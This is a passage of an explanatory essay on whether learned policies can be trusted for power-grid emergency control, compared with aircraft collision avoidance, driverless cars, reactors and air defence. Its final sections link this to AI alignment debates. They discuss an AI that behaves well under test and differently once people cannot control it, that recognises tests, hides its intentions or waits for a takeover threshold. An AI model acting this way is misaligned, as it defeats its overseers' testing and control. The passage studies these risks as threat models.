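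In such an emergency, a learned policy could work out the size of the shortage and disconnect everything necessary at once instead of in steps, but it would have to detect the separation, choose the load and open the breakers in a fraction of a second. In the Czech case it would also have needed control of more than twice as much load as the relays shed. It would have had a much better opportunity to help in the preceding eight minutes, when shedding some load in the affected area would have relieved the overloaded equipment and an operator would have had time to check the recommendation.

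Conventional schemes can also adapt to some extent. EPRI reports that some grids, particularly on small islands, already shed load faster when frequency falls quickly, and that several operators have redesigned their schemes to be more adaptive.

EPRI has found that load-shedding schemes have tended to disconnect less load than expected in major events over the past five years. Rooftop solar is one explanation. Suppose a neighbourhood uses 10 megawatts and its solar panels produce 7. Disconnecting it removes only 3 megawatts of demand from the grid. If the panels produce 12 megawatts, disconnecting the neighbourhood makes the shortage 2 megawatts worse. A relay set before the panels were installed will disconnect it anyway. The Iberian panel suggested equipment that stops a relay from disconnecting an area while that area is exporting power, which would solve this problem with one extra measurement.

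### How often protection acts wrongly

A few famous blackouts are a poor guide to how reliable automatic equipment is. NERC tracks protection systems more systematically by counting misoperations, in which protection acts when it should not or fails to act properly when it should. It divides that count by the total number of times protection systems operated, according to the *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, which oversees the grid in a region from the Great Lakes to the mid-Atlantic coast.

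| Region | Period | Misoperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Western North America | 2024 | 4.55% |
| Western North America | Last quarter of 2025 | 4.3% (53 cases; 1,223 operations) |
| Central North America | 2024 | Nearly 6% |
| Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic | 2024 | 7.22% (133 cases; 1,843 operations) |

WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) gives the annual figure for the West, and a later WECC report gives the quarterly one. The central figure comes from Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, which expected a similar rate for 2025. All three regions have improved. ReliabilityFirst, for example, had rates above 11 percent from 2016 to 2019.

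Human error still causes many misoperations. Incorrect settings caused 41 percent of misoperations in the West in 2024, compared with about a quarter in the older North American data that *NERC MISOPS* describes. The figures cover different areas, so they do not prove that settings have become worse, but they show that the problem is old.

Protection works correctly about 95 percent of the time, but NERC found misoperations in 34 of 60 transmission-related events in 2024 and in 46 of 70 the year before, according to RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs*. Part of the difference arises because large events involve many protection systems. If 17 systems are involved and each has an independent 5 percent chance of misoperating, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one will. A misoperation can also turn a minor fault into an event large enough to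 be counted. Either way, an operator planning for a major emergency should expect at least one protection misoperation.

These rates are only a rough benchmark for emergency control. Most protection systems disconnect one faulty line or transformer, which is simpler than deciding how to keep a region's grid stable. The figures also do not give a separate rate for remedial action schemes. If these schemes failed as often as ordinary protection, a learned policy would need 40 to 65 activations without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no worse. At two activations a year, that would take 20 to 33 years.

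### Comparing a field record with a simulated one

Fixed schemes probably perform better than their reputation suggests, because their failures get far more attention than their successes. The Czech collapse led to a national emergency and an international investigation, but hardly anyone outside the industry hears about it when a RAS disconnects a generator at the right moment and nothing else happens. In the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic region alone, protection systems operated correctly about 1,700 times in 2024.

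Learned policies have no such field record. The policy on the synthetic Texas grid scored higher than conventional relays in 99.7 percent of simulated emergencies, but that figure isn't comparable to a 95 percent success rate in the field, because the simulated grid had no loose couplings or defective valve relays. Equipment failures accounted for 44 percent of ReliabilityFirst's misoperations, or about 3 percent of all operations. Even if a learned policy always chose the right action, it could still fail about 3 percent of the time if it relied on similar equipment.

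A policy that works out its response from current measurements might reduce the remaining failures by avoiding some of the mistakes engineers make when they choose settings by hand. It could also introduce mistakes that would be harder to find. An engineer can look at the Czech scheme and calculate that 766 megawatts of load shedding will not cover a shortage of 1,800 megawatts. An engineer can also tell, without running a simulation, that a relay which measures only frequency cannot respond to high voltage. People can inspect a learned policy's reward and list of actions in the same way, but they cannot read its weights.

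But settings are useful as a safeguard only if somebody checks them. In South Australia, the grid operator did not know about the wind farms' limit on voltage dips until that limit had contributed to a blackout. In Spain, protection settings that broke the rules stayed in place until plants disconnected, and Gouverneur reports that investigators then had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish companies. Fixed schemes are most advantageous after a failure, when engineers can often find the setting responsible and correct it without changing how the rest of the scheme behaves. Retraining a neural network to correct one failure may also change how it behaves in other situations.

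## Is this the hardest case?

In aviation, as in power grids, a machine may have to act within seconds in a rare and dangerous situation. Aviation regulators have already accepted a decision rule that a computer calculated for such situations, so aviation is also a serious candidate for the hardest case.

A learned policy is harder to trust when real events are rare and unlike one another, when nobody can review an action in time or undo a wrong one, when engineers cannot run realistic trials, when no default action is safe, and when a single error can do great damage. The table gives a rough assessment of emergency control and five other tasks on each of these conditions.

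| | Grid emergency control | Aircraft collision avoidance | Driverless cars | Reactor shutdown | Slower grid control | Air and missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | A few a year, severe ones far fewer | Frequent alerts, very rare collisions | Constant | Rare at any one reactor | Every few minutes | Rare outside war |
| Variety | High | Low, usually two aircraft | High | Moderate | Moderate | High, because opponents adapt |
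| Undoing an action | Rarely possible in time | New advice possible within seconds | Often possible before a crash | Possible by restarting | Usually possible | Impossible after a hit |
| Time for review | None to minutes | Seconds | None, except in slow situations | None, but little need | Minutes | Seconds to minutes |
| Realistic trials | Partial | Yes, with safe spacing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not against a real opponent |
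| Safe default | Often none | Often none on a collision course | Usually stopping | Nearly always shutdown | Keeping present settings | Often none |
| Cost of one error | Up to tens of millions of people without power | Up to hundreds of lives | Usually a few lives at most | Lost output if needless | Usually small | From one aircraft to a wider war |

A task that is at least as bad as another in every row is the harder of the two, but if each is worse in some rows, the ranking depends on which rows matter most.

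### A rule that a computer calculated

Airliners carry a device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems likely, recommends a manoeuvre such as descending at 1,500 feet per minute. It is most active in the last minute before a possible collision. The United States made the devices compulsory on large aircraft after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986.

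TCAS, the present device, follows rules that engineers wrote. It projects both aircraft forward at constant velocity and assumes that the pilot will respond after five seconds (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). As air traffic grew, TCAS produced more needless warnings, but changing one rule could affect safety in ways that were hard to predict. The US Federal Aviation Administration therefore supported a replacement, ACAS X, whose rule comes from optimisation.

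ACAS X looks up its advice in a large table of numbers. For climbing and descending, five quantities describe the situation: the difference in height, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advice, and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely apart horizontally. For each combination $s$ and each possible piece of advice $a$, the table contains an expected total reward:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

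$R$ contains the penalties, which are large for a collision and small for giving, strengthening or reversing advice. $P$ is the probability that the situation will change from $s$ to $s'$. The program starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards one time step at a time.

This example of the trade-off uses invented penalties of 10,000 points for a collision and 50 for giving advice. If the chance of a collision is 0.4 percent without advice and 0.1 percent with a climb, the expected penalty is 40 points without advice and 60 with advice to climb, so ACAS X gives no advice. If the chances are 10 percent and 1 percent, the expected penalties are 1,000 and 150 points, so it advises the climb.

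The target used to train Huang and colleagues' load-shedding network has nearly the same form, but the network learned from one simulated outcome at a time and was trained on only some of the possible situations. The ACAS X program uses a probability for every outcome and calculates a value for every situation in the table. This is possible because there are only five quantities, which at ten levels each would give 100,000 combinations. A table for the network's 110 measurements would be impossibly large.

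Nobody trained ACAS X by trial and error, so it is not a learned policy in the usual sense. It raises a similar problem of trust, though, because a computer produced its rule from penalties and a model that people chose. The rule is stored as a table, so engineers can at least plot slices of it and look for oddities. In one slice of a simplified version, ACAS X oddly gives no advice just before a collision, because neither climbing nor descending would help by then.

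### Why aviation had data and trials

Jet airliners collide in mid-air about once every 650 million flight hours. They fly more than 75 million hours a year, so they collide about once every nine years, less often than large blackouts occur. But aircraft pass near each other constantly, and air traffic control tracks them as part of its normal work, so nobody had to cause or wait for an emergency to collect the data.

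Researchers extracted aircraft encounters from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States and fitted a statistical model of how aircraft move when they are close together. Designers could use the model to generate as many new encounters as they needed. Most encounters involve only two aircraft, and *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists just 16 possible advisories, plus a message that no action is necessary. By contrast, a grid emergency can involve thousands of devices, and the policy for the synthetic Texas grid could shed load at 258 places.

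The designers could also count a milder failure, the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Fewer than one in ten of these ends in a collision, so simulations produce many more of them than crashes. Engineers made dangerous encounters more common in the simulations and corrected the statistics afterwards. They also used reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failures, where a bad choice by the learning program harms nobody.

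*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X had 17 to 54 percent fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS, depending on the set of simulated encounters. TCAS was already a good system. In earlier simulations, it cut the estimated risk of collision by a factor of about 62 when both aircraft had it and their pilots followed its advice.

The evidence for ACAS X came from flight tests as well as simulation. Test crews flew 279 scripted encounters, all chosen so that the aircraft could stay safely apart throughout. Two aircraft can approach each other at different heights, near enough to test the warnings while leaving a gap, but engineers cannot bring a whole grid close to collapse with a similar guarantee of safety. Ordinary airline pilots then flew with ACAS X across the United States for nine months, and these flights showed that its traffic warnings and its tracking of other aircraft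 needed adjustment. In September 2018 RTCA, the US body that writes aviation equipment standards, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS.

Aircraft collision avoidance systems also keep producing evidence after they are deployed. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X recommends a manoeuvre, it broadcasts a message about the encounter, and regulators and researchers collect these messages. Many aircraft use the same logic, so an encounter in one country can reveal a flaw that affects aircraft in another, whereas a policy trained for one grid has no such shared record.

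Pilots carry out the advice but have little time to judge it. Aviation procedures require them to follow it even when an air traffic controller instructs otherwise. One crew followed the controller instead over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, and two aircraft collided. Katz, Moss and colleagues also blame TCAS's fixed assumptions, which worked badly when people behaved unexpectedly. The pilot's presence is therefore only a small part of the reason to trust such a device.

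ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, weakens the general argument against automating emergency decisions. Real collisions are very rare, a wrong manoeuvre can kill hundreds of people, and flying straight on may also be fatal, yet regulators accepted a computed rule. They could accept it because mild versions of the emergency are common, the problem is small, and crews can rehearse it safely. A severe grid emergency lacks these advantages.

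### What the proofs about neural networks covered

Researchers also trained neural networks to reproduce ACAS X tables in less memory. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked 45 such networks, built as an early prototype for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 units, which are on when they pass on a positive number unchanged and off when they turn a negative one into zero. This gives $2^{300}$ combinations of on and off units, too many to check one at a time.

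Reluplex searches for an input that would make a network break a stated rule. It treats the network as a set of linear equations and splits the problem into on and off cases only where it has to. If it finds no such input, the rule holds for every input in the stated range. The researchers proved, for example, that a network would always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was far enough away, and would never do so when it was close enough and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs would not alter the advice.

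This is stronger evidence than a long run of successful tests, which always leaves some inputs untried. But the proofs cover only the network's advice. They do not show that the aircraft will avoid a collision, which also depends on the sensors, how both aircraft move and the network's later advice.

Equally useful rules would be harder to find for a grid. Almost anyone would agree that a device should not report "clear of conflict" in the path of another aircraft. But in Tackett and colleagues' simulated attacks, disconnecting the same load helped in one case and did harm in another, so a rule like "shed load when the grid is becoming unstable" would not always be safe. Engineers could still prove that a policy follows narrower rules, such as never shedding load when all its measurements are normal.

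The version of ACAS X that regulators accepted for airliners uses the table, not the networks. Katz, Moss and colleagues describe deep reinforcement learning for this task as often brittle, and they expect that certifying neural networks will require new regulatory processes. Aviation has shown that an optimised rule can win acceptance, but not yet that a network like Huang and colleagues' can.

### How driverless cars built up a record

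In 2016, driverless cars seemed to face the same statistical barrier as emergency control. Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no deadlier than American drivers. Those drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the figure follows from the zero-failure bound:

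$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275\text{ million}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has almost covered that distance, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The published figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. Allowing for chance, three crashes are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the true reduction is at least 86 percent. Waymo also had 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury, 183 compared with about 1,024 for human drivers.

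The company made these calculations itself, but it used crash reports that US law requires, and other researchers can download the data. An independent body, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached a similar overall conclusion from a shorter record. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles.

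Waymo's record still has gaps. It covers city streets without much snow, and it combines many software versions because each has driven too few miles to assess separately. The record is therefore partly evidence about how Waymo develops and approves its software, and the latest version could be better or worse than the combined results. Waymo also says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths alone. At the 2016 rate, average American drivers would have had only about three deaths over this distance, so even a record of no deaths would barely be enough to show a difference.

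Driving consists of a huge number of small risks, so evidence accumulates quickly for everything short of a death. Waymo reported in an earlier update that its fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week. Human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes in that distance. A grid whose emergency control activates twice a year would take seven and a half years to provide 15 tests of a policy.

Each mistake a self-driving car makes also does limited damage. A crash may kill someone, but it does not make cars crash across the rest of the city, and the company can study it before the next one. Waymo's cars can ask a remote worker for information when a situation is confusing, and a car that is unsure can usually stop. Stopping is not always safe, since another driver may hit the car, but it is a much better default than any available on a collapsing grid.

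### Reactors and the value of a safe default

Reactor protection shows how much a good default can make up for scarce experience. When measurements pass a set limit, control rods drop into the reactor core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Serious accidents are extremely rare and a mistake could be disastrous, but the protection system does not have to choose among many actions, because the default is to shut the reactor down when there is doubt.

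Shutting down a reactor is nearly always safe, but the core can still overheat because its radioactive material continues to produce heat. A reactor that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 200 immediately after shutdown. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down as intended after the earthquake, but the tsunami then knocked out their cooling and three cores melted. So operators also need reliable cooling, but they do not need to reconsider the decision to shut down.

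A dependable default also makes it easier to experiment with other kinds of control. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, reports that Purdue University engineers adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first for the United States. The test covered ordinary power changes, not protection. If a controller for that task makes a mistake, a separate system can shut the reactor down, and the main consequence is an interrupted experiment.

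A grid operator cannot shut down a grid in the same way, because doing so would cause the blackout the operator is trying to prevent. Shutting down a reactor can even worsen a grid emergency by removing a large source of power.

### Learned control on slower grid tasks

Routine voltage control uses much of the same equipment as emergency control but is far easier to test. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* trained and tested a voltage policy on about 9,000 snapshots of the East China grid, taken every five minutes. A month of normal operation provides that many snapshots, while a grid with two emergency activations a year would take 4,500 years to provide as many activations. Successive snapshots are very similar, so they amount to far fewer independent tests, but they still cover many ordinary conditions.

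The policy brought voltages back to between 97 and 107 percent of normal within two rounds of adjustments in all of the roughly 3,000 snapshots the researchers set aside for testing. They trained another policy to relieve five heavily used transmission routes by changing the output of 150 generators. Using almost 52,000 snapshots from the first seven months of 2020, it learned to bring the routes below 90 percent of their limits within three rounds, without changing generation by more than 5 percent.

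The software ran in a provincial control centre alongside an existing automatic voltage controller, but the detailed results come from saved snapshots. The paper does not make clear how often equipment on the live grid carried out the policies' commands. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, which describes the prototype in Jiangsu's control centre, also relies on numerical studies of real snapshots. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with staff at ISO New England, which operates the grid in six US states. They still described real-world use as "underexplored" in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*.

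Field evidence from power stations is firmer. Su and colleagues report that a learned policy raised combustion efficiency in Chinese coal plants by up to about half a percent within an hour. Engineers could measure the benefit almost immediately and restore the old settings if efficiency did not improve.

Control-room staff have similar advantages when a policy adjusts voltages, because they have time to review each proposed change and the next cycle can correct a poor one. The East China researchers recommend retraining the policy every day. This is reasonable for voltage control, which produces 288 new snapshots a day, but a task with two emergencies a year produces too little new data for daily retraining.

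Some faster tasks are also fairly easy to test. China Daily (2025) reported that an AI-driven system in Shenzhen restored power in 17 seconds after a simulated fault at a 110-kilovolt substation, 95 percent faster than people could. The report does not say whether the system had learned its response. The trial was possible because restoration begins after customers have lost power, so if the system fails to act, they wait a few minutes longer for an operator. Designers must still prevent the system from reconnecting a damaged line, but a separate check can often do that.

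### Where a machine might face something harder

Air defence is a plausible candidate. A ship's crew may have less than a minute to decide whether a fast-approaching object is a missile or a friendly aircraft. A mistake can sink the ship or kill the people in a friendly aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down one British and one American jet, killing all three airmen.

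Air defence is harder than emergency grid control partly because opponents study the defence and try to act unexpectedly. Someone attacking a grid might do the same, but a storm does not. The worst possible error is also greater, because shooting down the wrong aircraft could start or widen a war. But armed forces can practise with real equipment against target drones, which is closer to the real event than any test a grid operator can stage. When there is time, they can also often refuse to engage a target until a person has identified it.

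Deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons is harder in two respects, because the emergency is rarer and a mistake could do more harm. No country has faced a real nuclear missile attack, so there is no record of correct decisions under one, and an error could kill millions of people. False alarms do happen, as in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported missiles that did not exist and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the report was wrong. But leaders have minutes instead of fractions of a second, and a country whose weapons can survive an attack does not have to respond at once. It can therefore leave the decision to people, which a grid operator cannot do in the fastest emergencies.

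### How far the claim survives

Within grid control, emergency stability control looks like the hardest task to entrust to a learned policy. Ordinary protection relays can act faster, but each usually disconnects a single line or transformer, and together they act thousands of times a year. Restarting a grid after a total blackout is about as rare as the worst emergencies, but operators have hours to do it and can try again if an attempt fails, as they did in Spain and Portugal.

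Emergency control also seems harder than the other civilian tasks in the table. Collision avoidance is harder in some rows, because aircraft collisions are rarer than blackouts and more likely to kill. But designers of collision-avoidance devices have plenty of data on near misses, can run realistic trials, and work on a problem with few variables. These advantages matter most for finding a flaw before it causes a disaster. Driverless cars meet more varied situations than aircraft do, but their constant use makes up for it.

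The claim fails if it includes military decisions. In air defence, the source of danger can adapt more and the possible harm is greater, while emergency control allows less time and its trials provide weaker evidence. It is not obvious which of these differences matter more. Emergency control is therefore one of the hardest cases, and only when the policy has enough authority to cause a collapse. A policy that can disconnect no more than 300 megawatts, on a grid that engineers have shown can withstand its mistakes, may be easier to trust than a device that tells an airliner to climb or descend.

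## The parallel with AI systems whose first serious failure could be catastrophic

A learned policy with enough authority to cause a collapse has to work the first time a severe emergency tests it. Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, believe that developers of very capable systems will face the same problem on a much larger scale. In their view, the first serious failure could kill everyone or permanently take control away from people.

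### The first critical try

The best-known version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of the dangers of AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that alignment has to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems before then, but after that point a large enough failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

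Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success and would accept a powerful system with less than a 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people. He does not call alignment impossible, and thinks people would work out which ideas succeed if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

Developers cannot train a system by letting it do something lethal and then correcting it. They have to train it in safe conditions and rely on the result to hold in dangerous ones. Yudkowsky gives two reasons it might not. A more capable system has options that a weaker one lacks, and some problems may first appear at higher capability, or return there after they seemed fixed.

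Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, developed the point in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement *A Closer Look at Before and After* separates the time before an AI system could kill everyone from the time after. Developers have to align the system in the first period, and the alignment has to hold in the second, when nobody can test it safely. The supplement compares this to making a co-worker the mock dictator of a town to see if they would abuse real power over a country. The test is poor because the townspeople are watching and can still take the job away.

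Developers could try to fake the dangerous conditions by convincing a weaker AI that it had a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a system weak enough to fool differs from one that can find a real opportunity. To predict the stronger system's behavior from the weaker one's, developers would need a theory of how an AI's thinking changes as it becomes more capable, and they could not fully test that theory in advance.

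Developers will learn something from earlier systems, but they may not learn enough. Yudkowsky argues this in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where he disagrees with critics who took all this to mean that experiments are useless. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) France, for example, had fought Germany before and spent years fortifying its border. It could survive losing soldiers and even battles in 1940, but it could not lose the campaign and then try again with better fortifications.

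### When single decisions matter little

The argument depends on how much harm one decision can do. *Low-stakes alignment*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes the easier case, where no small number of decisions matters much. If a system behaves badly, developers collect the new data and retrain it before it does anything irreversible. A change in conditions then causes only temporary losses, because retraining eventually catches up.

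Christiano also gives a formal version. Suppose a system makes $T$ decisions, a single decision can change the outcome's value by at most $\rho$, and the system makes $k$ decisions before developers can retrain it on the results. The goal is to keep its total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, within

$$C\,\rho\,k\sqrt{T}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The product $\rho k$ is the damage that the system can do before retraining. Since $\sqrt{T}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall shrinks as decisions accumulate. Over 10,000 decisions it is at most a hundredth of $C\rho k$ per decision. Mathematicians have proved such limits for a simple class of training problems. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but has no proof.

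Suppose, for illustration, that a poor voltage setting costs at most \$1,000. If an operator makes 288 decisions a day and retrains the policy daily, $\rho k$ is \$288,000. Now suppose that each megawatt-hour customers lose costs them \$10,000. An emergency action that blacks out 30,000 megawatts for ten hours would then cost \$3 billion. Retraining after every activation would reduce $k$ to 1, but $\rho k$ would still be \$3 billion. At two activations a year, 10,000 decisions would take 5,000 years.

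A cap on the policy's authority changes $\rho$ directly. If the policy can disconnect only 300 megawatts, and operators need an hour to reconnect them, a mistake costs \$3 million, a thousandth as much. This estimate is reliable only if engineers have shown that the mistake cannot start a cascade.

Christiano's definition of low stakes assumes that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize control, but conditions could still deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people do not understand. Similarly, before the Iberian blackout, operators reconnected lines one after another to calm the swings in power, and together those steps helped raise the voltage.

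Christiano divides alignment into the low-stakes problem and the problem of handling catastrophes, and says he does not quite know how to define the second. Grid engineers, by contrast, can state in hertz and kilovolts which conditions would bring down a grid, then check in simulation whether the grid reaches them under a given policy.

### How the premises compare

Both arguments hold that a developer can rely on deploying a system, observing what goes wrong and correcting it only when failures are recoverable. If a single failure would be intolerable, the evidence has to come before deployment, from conditions that differ from the ones that matter. A reader who commented on *Irretrievability* described the problem as a system going off course faster than its controller can correct it, a description that a grid engineer would recognise.

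The five premises behind the case for withholding trust from learned policies carry over to very capable AI unevenly.

| Premise | Grid emergency control | Very capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases are rare and differ from each other | A few a year, in varied conditions | None so far, and the first would involve a new kind of system |
| Nobody can undo a wrong action in time | The grid collapses, but people can restart it | People may permanently lose the ability to correct anything |
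| Nobody can review an action first | True in the fastest emergencies | Developers have time before release, perhaps little afterwards |
| Nobody can safely run a realistic trial | Live tests take place on a healthy grid | Live tests involve systems too weak to take control |
| Real cases supply too little data | Decades of clean operation prove little | No data from the conditions that matter |

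The closest match is in the fourth row. The Bonneville Power Administration switches on its dynamic brake for tests only when swings on the western grid are dying away quickly, so its engineers never see how a new controller behaves on a grid close to collapse. AI developers likewise choose test conditions they expect to survive, and in both cases choosing safe conditions is part of the reason the test differs from the real event.

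The third row is the weakest match, because a load-shedding policy may have 0.2 seconds to act, while an AI company can spend months examining a system before releasing it. Those months help only if people can tell a good system from a bad one. Christiano is fairly optimistic that they can, because he thinks checking a proposal is much easier than producing one in almost every field of research. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right.

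Grid operators also differ from AI developers in that they cannot avoid the problem. Lightning strikes a line whether or not the operator is ready, and doing nothing may black out the region. An AI developer could choose not to build a dangerous system, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares want. But *AGI Ruin* argues that restraint by the leading developers only delays the danger, and guesses that five other developers would reach a dangerous level within two years of the first. On that view, developers also face an emergency, though a slower one.

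### Why the grid problem is easier

A grid can recover from a collapse. Spain and Portugal restored power within a day of their 2025 blackout, and investigators spent months working out what had gone wrong. If a policy fails in 1 percent of emergencies, 100 emergencies will lead to about one collapse on average, and the grid will operate again afterwards. If failures were permanent, the system would have to get through all 100 without one, and the chance of that is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent. A failure rate that a utility might tolerate could therefore be far too high for a system whose failure can't be reversed.

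There are also many grids, so operators can learn from failures elsewhere. A blackout in Spain can lead a German operator to check its voltage controls, and the failure of a policy trained for one grid may reveal a weakness in the training method used for others. A permanent loss of human control over AI would probably affect the whole world, leaving nowhere to apply the lesson.

Grid engineers understand most of the physics. After the 1996 blackout in the western United States, they could correct their model until it reproduced the collapse. Nobody has an equally good theory of how a large neural network will behave in a situation it was not trained on.

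However, known physics offers less protection than it seems to. *Irretrievability* describes the loss of Mars Observer, an \$813 million NASA probe that stopped communicating three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars in 1993. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during the 11-month flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant chemistry and had learned from earlier probes, but no test on Earth had reproduced those 11 months. The inverters that misread the frequency during the Blue Cut fire in 2016 were a similar case, since the physics was simple but apparently nobody had thought to apply it.

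The largest difference is that a load-shedding network has no aims. It performs the same calculation in testing and in service, so identical measurements always produce identical commands. Training may lead it to exploit an error in the simulator, but it cannot recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

A sufficiently capable AI system might behave well while people can still control it and differently once they can't. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the King Lear problem, after Shakespeare's king, who has to decide how much power to give each daughter before he gives up the throne. How they treat him while he rules is a poor guide to how they will treat him afterwards.

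This changes what a test result is worth. Suppose half of all candidate systems have a dangerous flaw, and a test passes every sound system but only 5 percent of flawed ones. A system that passes has a 95 percent chance of being sound:

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5\times 0.05} = 0.95$$

If flawed systems can recognise the test and always pass it, the 0.05 becomes 1 and the result falls to 50 percent, where the assessor started. Repeating the test a thousand times would not raise it. For a load-shedding policy, by contrast, more tests in new conditions add evidence, even if slowly.

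### Does the danger arrive gradually?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts much of the general argument, including that there will be a first critical try and that AI systems might permanently disempower people in an abrupt "coup". But he argues that Yudkowsky often blurs the idea of a first critical try with the much stronger claim that nobody can learn about alignment from earlier failures. He points out that researchers can build small examples of alignment failures, and that they can study deception before any system is good enough at it to be dangerous.

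Christiano also disputes that alignment methods must survive one drastic change. He thinks developers will probably keep training systems as their abilities grow, so each method only has to carry over to a slightly more capable system. He worries more about institutions, because companies can sell useful AI products without solving alignment, and ordinary commercial failure will therefore not force them to solve it in time.

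Reviewers of the 2025 book made related objections. Collier argues in *More Was Possible* (2025) that the single chance depends on AI abilities leaping ahead suddenly, and that continuous progress, even if fairly fast, would give developers more than one. Kraus finds in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a "clean break" between systems that are safe to study and systems past the point of no return. Without such a break, developers could keep using each generation of AI to help align the next.

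Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gives the most detailed account of the gradual view in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He pictures a long series of models, each slightly more capable than the last and trusted with slightly longer tasks, so researchers would never have to go straight from a chatbot that gives out a drug recipe to a machine that can take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that even if progress is continuous, people still have to generalise from failures they can observe to a failure that would kill them.

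Gradual change in a system's abilities can produce a sudden change in what it does. Frequency falls smoothly after a power station disconnects, but a relay set to 49 hertz does nothing at 49.01 and then cuts off a block of customers at 49. Another participant in the discussion of Barak's post imagined a similar AI. Its estimated chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it acts when the estimate reaches 23 percent. Developers would see 22 days of good behaviour. If they could trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it would act on day 18, when its real chance was only 18 percent. They would have a better opportunity to stop it, but the risk would still be serious. An engineer can look up a relay's threshold, but nobody knows whether an AI system would have one, or where it would be.

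Barak thinks such patience is unlikely. Present systems are not perfect at anything, so it would be odd if they were perfect at hiding their intentions. Many copies of models from several companies would also be running at once, and some would probably reveal their intentions. If each of 20 copies had an independent 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance of catching at least one would be 88 percent. But copies of the same model are not independent, and they may all behave the same way.

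These replies weaken Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster more than they weaken the demand for evidence beforehand. Small steps make it more likely that a method that worked on one model will work on the next, but they do not show that the step into dangerous conditions resembles the earlier ones. In the 1996 blackout, for example, a gradual fall in voltage was enough to make the direct-current line to California start worsening the swings.

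### Smaller failures as warnings

If danger grows gradually, smaller disasters may come first. The EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that raises concern and so makes a worse one less likely, but people often use the term for much smaller events. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the older expectation of no warning looks weaker now that AI systems have proved very good at some tasks and poor at others. It adds that progress may be slower than early writers assumed.

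Yudkowsky and Soares expect any clear disaster to come from a much weaker system than the ones they fear. They write in *Will there be warning shots?* that "superintelligences don't give warning shots", because a system able to defeat everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. This is compatible with Barak's view that lesser failures will come earlier, but he and they disagree about how much those failures would reveal about later systems.

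A warning is useful only if it comes early enough and people respond to it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* examines several possible events, including pandemics caused by AI and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and concludes that there may well be no warning that produces an adequate response. Barak also concedes that humanity could have many chances to get AI safety right and miss them all.

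Grid history partly supports both sides. Engineers learned from the Blue Cut fire and corrected the inverters that had misread the frequency, but this fixed only part of the problem, and large losses of wind and solar power continued for years.

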